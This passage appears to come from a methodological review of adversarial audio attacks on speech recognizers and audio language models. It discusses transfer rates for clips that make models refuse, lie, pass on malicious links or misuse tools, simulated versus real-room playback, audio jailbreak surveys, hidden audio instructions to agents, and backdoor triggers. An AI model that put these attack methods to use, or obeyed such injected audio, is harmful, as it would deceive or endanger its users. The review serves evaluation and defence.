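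| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny being able to process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 72% | 45% |

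Each figure comes from 50 trials that had already succeeded on the open model, so it measures how often successful trials transfer, not how often the whole attack succeeds. Each trial combines an altered clip with a user's request. Behaviours other than tool misuse had only two target responses each on average, and the standard set-up used one clip per response, so the 50 trials for a behaviour may involve very few different clips.

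Even the hosted counterparts did not reach 100% success. They may differ from the open versions, and the team did not know how the services format tool instructions. Chance also plays a part, since a trial that succeeded with one decoding seed may fail with another. Rerunning the 50 selected trials on the open model would show how much of the loss comes from chance.

The result for Voxtral Small is the most informative about shared encoders. Changing the language model lowered the average from 72% to 45%, so much of the attack's effect, but not all of it, came through the shared encoder. The drop was largest for precise outputs, and only 14% of trials produced the malicious link. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that transfer between model families remains insufficient. None of these figures came from audio played through a loudspeaker, and they leave tests on real devices to future work.

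Shared encoders also affect how to count recognizers. If an attack succeeds on five products that all contain the same encoder, the result may be closer to one success repeated five times than to broad transfer. A paper that claims transfer should report what is known about the models each target was built from, and test at least one target that is unlikely to be related to the model used to make the clips.

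### Results on services that change

Two of the three commercial models have "latest" in their full names, as in Voxtral-Mini-latest, so those names may refer to different models a few months later. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that updates may make their results hard to reproduce. Smart speakers have the same problem, and their recognizers usually don't even have a version name to report.

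Measuring how long a clip keeps working would require playing it to the same product on two dates some months apart. The DeepSpeech test across three releases comes closest among the work discussed so far, but it used files instead of playback, and an open recognizer whose old versions remain available. Guo and colleagues played original Devil's Whisper clips about three years after their publication, but for a different purpose. Yu and colleagues made new clips when they re-ran FakeBob, so they tested whether the method still works, not whether old clips do. This is too little evidence to estimate how quickly attacks on commercial products stop working.

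A retest would also need a baseline from the first date. Suppose a team plays many clips once each and keeps those that work. If each clip works half the time, about half of the kept clips will fail a year later even if the product has not changed. The team should therefore play the kept clips again on the first date and use that second round as the baseline. Playing ordinary commands on both dates would show whether the room or the equipment had changed. The team could also record each play and run the recordings through an archived open recognizer on which the clips work. This would help to distinguish a weaker playback chain from an updated service.

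If an attack succeeds on a service with no version number, a dated result still proves that the service accepted the clip that day under the test conditions. A later failure doesn't refute that result, but the result doesn't show that the product is vulnerable now. An update that stops old clips may not stop the attack, since attackers could optimize new clips against the updated version. Testers have to try this before they can claim that the product has become safer.

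## Whether simulation can stand in for playback tests

Researchers can repeat a simulated playback test exactly, even years later, if somebody has kept the clips, the room responses and the recognizer, but they can't do that with a smart speaker in a living room. Simulation is also far faster. *Room for Error* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 8 million evaluations, which only simulation makes practical. Yakura and Sakuma needed more than 18 hours for 5,000 plays, and at that pace 8 million would take over three years of continuous playing.

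Simulation also gives the tester more control. For *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing ordinary speech from a distance, fifteen people each read 80 sentences in an anechoic chamber, and software then placed the recordings in simulated rooms. Each of the nine conditions changes one acoustic factor while the talkers, sentences and random noise stay the same, so a difference in word error rate must come from that factor. The team reports that its method of computing room acoustics has passed checks against measurement.

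Simulated playback tests are faster than real ones and cover thousands of conditions rather than a few. The argument for making simulation the common benchmark rests on these advantages and on anyone being able to repeat the tests. But a benchmark for attacks in real rooms also needs simulated success to predict real success, which speed and coverage don't guarantee.

### AS2T and its "real" column

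The *AS2T* team simulated playback because they considered a large and thorough physical test too difficult. They made clips from the speech of enrolled speakers, and a clip succeeded if the recognizer identified it as any other enrolled speaker. They computed 2,000 room responses with the image-source method, used 1,000 to make the clips and kept the other 1,000 for testing. They also tested the clips with 325 responses that other researchers had measured in real rooms. They simulated playing each clip once.

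The table shows success rates for the smallest of the four limits on the alteration's size. Even that limit was still four times the usual one in the team's file tests.

| Included when making the clips | Computed rooms | Measured rooms | White noise as strong as the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.3% | 80.0% | 1.3% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| Simulated rooms | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.7% |
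| Both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.4% |

Although the paper labels the measured-room column "Real", software combined each clip with a measured room response, and no loudspeaker played the clips. The abstract correctly describes the evaluation as simulated, but the list of contributions describes voices that "remain effective when being played over-the-air".

The table has no row for unaltered speech, a control needed to evaluate an untargeted attack. For white noise, the plain attack can serve as that control. Its success rate was 1.3%, meaning the recognizer rarely misidentified the speaker, so the noise can't have caused many errors. The reverberation results include no such check.

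The scores are also too high to compare methods, because nearly every clip passes the test. The team credits simulated rooms with raising success in measured rooms by 19 percentage points, but random noise alone raised it by almost as much. Either method may be better in a real room.

### Room for Error

Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers have ignored acoustic factors that affect how noticeable an attack is and how a room's geometry changes the sound. They combine real-world tests with a new simulator and report that "acoustic awareness" increases word error rates by up to 94.5% on the recognizers Whisper and wav2vec.

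The 94.5% figure is a relative increase in word error rate, not a success rate. It would take a word error rate of 20% to about 39%, or one of 50% to about 97%. It is also the largest increase found, not the average. If errors were measured against what the speaker said, taking acoustics into account made the attacks look stronger.

In Ettenhofer and colleagues' office test, by contrast, the success rate fell from 86.16% in simulation to zero. The two results are compatible because an attacker who accounts for acoustics can do much better than one who ignores them, and both can still do worse in a real room than in the simulator.

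The abstract of *Room for Error* mentions real-world testing but does not report a comparison of simulated and real playback for the same clips. That comparison matters more than the number of evaluations. With 8 million independent evaluations, the random error in a success rate would be less than 0.04 percentage points, but the simulated rate could still differ from the real one by 50 points.

Cullen and colleagues also propose a "Dual-Form Signal to Noise Ratio", which separates how noticeable an attack is at its source from how effective it is at the victim's device. Suppose someone speaks one metre from a device while a loudspeaker four metres from it plays the attack, and each produces 60 dB at one metre. In open air, the attack reaches the device at 48 dB, 12 dB below the speech. For a listener one metre from the loudspeaker and four metres from the talker, the attack is 12 dB above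 the speech. An ordinary test on audio files mixes the two sounds at a single ratio, so it cannot represent both positions.

A ratio calculated from files can also mislead readers about loudness. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack that plays an altered environmental sound before the speech, and reports the signal-to-noise ratio between the altered sound and the original. A high ratio doesn't mean the sound is quiet, since a faithful copy of a loud noise is also loud.

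### From simulated success to a real room

Success in simulation shows that a clip will work in a room only if three assumptions hold. The real playback conditions must lie within the range the simulator covers. The effects the simulator omits must not matter for the recognizer under attack. The clip must also succeed by a large enough margin that small errors in the simulation would not make it fail in the room.

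#### Whether the simulated range includes real rooms

*AS2T* appears to cover a wide range. Its simulated rooms have sides of 1 to 50 metres, ceilings of 2 to 5 metres, and absorption coefficients of 0.2 to 0.8, meaning that the surfaces absorb between 20% and 80% of the sound energy that hits them. A standard approximation, Sabine's formula, gives the reverberation time in seconds as

0.161 × V ÷ (S × a)

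where V is the volume in cubic metres, S the total area of the walls, floor and ceiling in square metres, and a the absorption coefficient. The table applies it to the three ordinary rooms in which the *Imperio* team played their clips, assuming square floors, three-metre ceilings and the lowest absorption in the *AS2T* range.

| Room | Floor area | Longest simulated time at this size | Measured time |
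|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 31 m² | 0.58 s | 0.64 s |
| Meeting room | 38 m² | 0.61 s | 0.74 s |
| Lecture room | 77 m² | 0.72 s | 0.80 s |

All three rooms reverberated for longer than simulated rooms of the same size. The simulator can produce these reverberation times with higher ceilings or larger floors, but the reflections then arrive in a different pattern. A real room can therefore fall within the simulator's range for each setting and still be unlike any simulated room. The simulated distances also start at 1.06 metres, while many researchers have played clips from half a metre away.

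Even a room inside the range can defeat the clips. Ettenhofer and colleagues' office was probably one.

There is good evidence that an attacker's clip can work in a room it was not optimized for. *Metamorph* succeeded in a building that its room responses didn't cover, and *Imperio*'s general clips produced as many full phrases as those adapted to the laboratory. In *AS2T*, clips made with computed rooms did only 0.1 percentage points worse in measured ones.

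Another problem is that a benchmark's average depends on its mix of rooms. If *AS2T* divided its computed rooms equally among its three size classes, a third of them had floors of at least 900 square metres. Few people keep a smart speaker in a room that large. The 325 measured responses are closer to ordinary conditions, but they come from only 11 places, one of them an anechoic room, so they vary much less than responses from 325 different places would.

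#### Whether the omitted effects matter

*AS2T* concludes that equipment distortion has only a minor effect, because attack success was just 5.3 points lower with measured responses than with computed ones. This comparison can't isolate the equipment's effect, since the rooms and distances also differed, and it leaves out the equipment's non-linear effects. The listed loudspeakers include Genelec studio monitors and a Bose model, but no phones, laptops or smart speakers, so the result is weak evidence about the equipment in most homes.

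Protopopov considers the frequency responses of most commercial loudspeakers and microphones similar enough to represent with a single filter, which he applies before and after the room simulation. But in the FakeBob tests, changing only the phone lowered the success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points. A linear filter also would not have predicted the microphone overload in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*.

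The effect of leaving out a playback simulator can vary greatly between recognizers. In Li, Wang and colleagues' phone-to-phone test, 90.8% of the clips made without one still fooled the X-vector verifier, but only 2.1% fooled RawNet3. A tester who has validated a simulator on one recognizer therefore still needs to check it on the next.

Leaving a physical effect out of a simulation can also make an attack look too weak. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests hidden audio instructions to AI agents, including inaudible attacks. Such attacks typically use ultrasound, which a microphone's non-linear response can convert into a signal that the recognizer processes. A linear simulation omits this conversion, so it would predict that the attacks always fail. In the paper's physical tests, the inaudible attacks weakened more visibly with distance than the others. The team attributes this to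 their dependence on signal strength and hardware.

Noise suppression is another example. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) attacked four neural networks that remove noise from speech. Adding noise that was hard to hear could make each network's output unintelligible, including in simulated over-the-air settings. A simulation that models only the sound's path to the microphone would miss this weakness in a device that uses such a network. However, their over-the-air result is also simulated, so it needs the same checks.

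Testers can reduce the problem by adding device effects to the simulation one at a time. If an effect hardly changes the results, it is probably unimportant for that recognizer and attack. This method cannot show whether an effect matters if nobody has thought to add it.

#### How much margin a clip has

A simulated success rate counts the clips that crossed the decision boundary but doesn't measure how far they crossed it. Suppose a clip's margin is its distance past the boundary in simulation, and the unmodelled effects of real playback shift it by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three clips with margins of 0.1, 1 and 2 all succeed in simulation, but their chances of success in real playback are 54%, 84% and 98%. If playback also reduces the margins by 1 on average, the chances fall to 18%, 50% and 84%.

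Optimizers that stop at the first success, or that make the alteration as quiet as possible, tend to produce clips with small margins.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from attacks that probably have larger margins. The *GhostPrefix* team tested their attack in an office and an apartment and concluded that robustness training carries over from files to physical playback. They used the same success measures for both, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. To show that the training was responsible, a team would also have to play clips made without it in the same rooms.

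*GhostWord* (2026) reports only a modest loss after playback in a small office, with the loudspeaker about 1.5 metres from the microphone. But this is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a recognizer's training so that a particular sound, the trigger, causes a chosen error. Because the recognizer has learned to respond to the trigger, a backdoor can have a much larger margin than an alteration that has to fool an untampered recognizer. The team also controlled the timing of the trigger relative to the speech, which an attacker in a room would have to match while somebody was talking.

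Testers can estimate each clip's margin in simulation by adding filtering, noise or timing errors until the clip fails, much as Sadasivan and colleagues did in their defence tests. A report could then give the share of clips that still work at each level of disturbance. This would be more informative than testing in another thousand simulated rooms, although testers would still need to play clips over the air to know how large a disturbance to expect.

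### Correcting a simulator with a few real plays

A sensible compromise is to simulate many clips and play a random sample of them. The tester measures the difference between the simulated and real success rates in the sample, then corrects the overall simulated rate by that amount. Statisticians call this a difference estimator.

Suppose 70% of 10,000 clips succeed in simulation, and the tester plays 100 of them once each, with these results:

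| | Succeeds in the room | Fails in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 48 | 24 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 26 |

In this sample, 72% of clips succeed in simulation and 50% in the room, a difference of 22 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 clips is 70% − 22 points = 48%. This correction removes the simulator's average error, at least for the room and equipment in the sample.

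The 10,000 simulated tests add disappointingly little precision. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 real plays alone, which is about the improvement that 17 more real plays would give. The gain is small because simulation and playback disagree on 26 of the 100 clips. If they disagreed on only ten, with eight clips working only in simulation and two only in the room, the standard error would be 3.1 points, which would otherwise take nearly 260 real plays to achieve.

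A calibrated simulator can therefore save a lot of work, but only if it predicts the results for individual clips well, not just the average success rate. The correction also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Correcting results for one office doesn't show how wrong the simulator is for a kitchen, so a tester who wants to cover many rooms has to play some clips in several of them.

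The clips used for calibration must not also serve as the final test, which was the weakness of Ettenhofer and colleagues' 8.40%.

### Playback in recent surveys

Surveys influence which results later researchers treat as physical evidence, and two 2026 surveys of audio language models approach the question very differently. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting models to answer harmful requests and defines the success rate as the share of those requests that produce an unsafe response. The definition does not specify how the audio reaches the model.

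In their own experiments, they converted 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech and submitted the audio as files to ten open models. They judge how practical an attack is by its success rate, computing requirements, delay, number of queries and detectability, but not by whether it still works when played through a loudspeaker. Their review of adversarial signals mentions physical robustness in a clause about Sadasivan and colleagues' work.

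The difference between submitting audio files and playing them aloud affects how readers should interpret the survey's ranking. The most successful attack varied the voice, accent, emotion or language of a request, and it counted as successful if any version worked. Its success rate averaged 45.8%, compared with 7.1% for plain spoken requests. Trying another version as a file takes only time and computation, but in a room the attacker has to play each version aloud, and people may notice.

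Feng and colleagues also treat reverberation, along with changes to pitch and speed, as something that can help an attack. Some attacks on audio language models might therefore succeed more often when played in a room than when tested from files.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on audio agents that run at least partly on local devices in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*. Their framework covers the path of sound from capture to the agent's action, and they argue that testers should evaluate the final deployed configuration. A developer may have compressed the model or reduced its numerical precision to fit the device. Some systems also switch between a local and a remote model during use, so two plays of the same clip could reach different models.

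A product may use a compressed version of the model that researchers test in simulation. Even a good room simulator then feeds audio to the wrong model, which is a strong reason to test the finished product.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a broader survey, divides audio attacks into digital and physical ones. Like the older surveys, it has no separate category for simulated playback.

### What a report needs

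A success rate is hard to interpret without the following details, whether the playback was real or simulated.

| Detail | What to report | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery path | File, cable, simulated playback, record-and-upload or live device, for every rate | Did a loudspeaker play the clip, and did a product respond? |
| Devices | Loudspeaker, microphone and recording software | Could the result depend on one phone? |
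| Positions | Room size, reverberation time, distance, angle and obstacles | How much reflected sound reached the microphone? |
| Levels | Attack, speech and background noise at the microphone, and the attack where a listener might stand | Did the attack work only because it was loud? |
| Attempts | Every clip the team tried to make, and how they chose those they played | Does the rate leave out failures? |
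| Plays | Number of plays and successes for each clip, with decoding seeds counted separately | Do a few good clips account for the average? |
| Controls | Ordinary speech through the same path | How many errors does playback cause by itself? |
| Recognizer | Version, settings, known parent model and test date | Can anyone repeat the test, and on what? |

The write-up of a simulated test also needs to include the source of the room responses, the range of each setting, the effects in the model, and which responses the team used to make the clips and which to test them. Publishing the responses and random seeds would let others repeat the test, which is one of the main reasons for using simulation.

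*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) uses a design that others could copy. The team tested 204 randomly selected ordinary speech samples as files, then played samples from an iPad Pro and recorded them on a MacBook Pro one metre away. Both tests were run with and without the trigger, so readers can separate the trigger's effect from that of playback. With 204 independent samples, the 95% margin of error for a success rate near 50% would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also includes ordinary speech in its playback test, but neither design shows how results vary between rooms.

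Reports should also describe positions precisely enough for a reader to reconstruct them. *Piggybacking on Perception* kept the attack source half a metre from the device, moved it from 0 to 90 degrees in 15-degree steps, and played a mixture of ordinary speech and the hidden instruction at each angle. If both sounds came from the same loudspeaker, the test shows how the device's sensitivity varies with direction, but not what happens when the user and the attacker are in different places.

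Most of these details require no extra experiments. Ordinary-speech controls do, but a team could run 100 of them in about 22 minutes at Yakura and Sakuma's pace of about 13 seconds per play.
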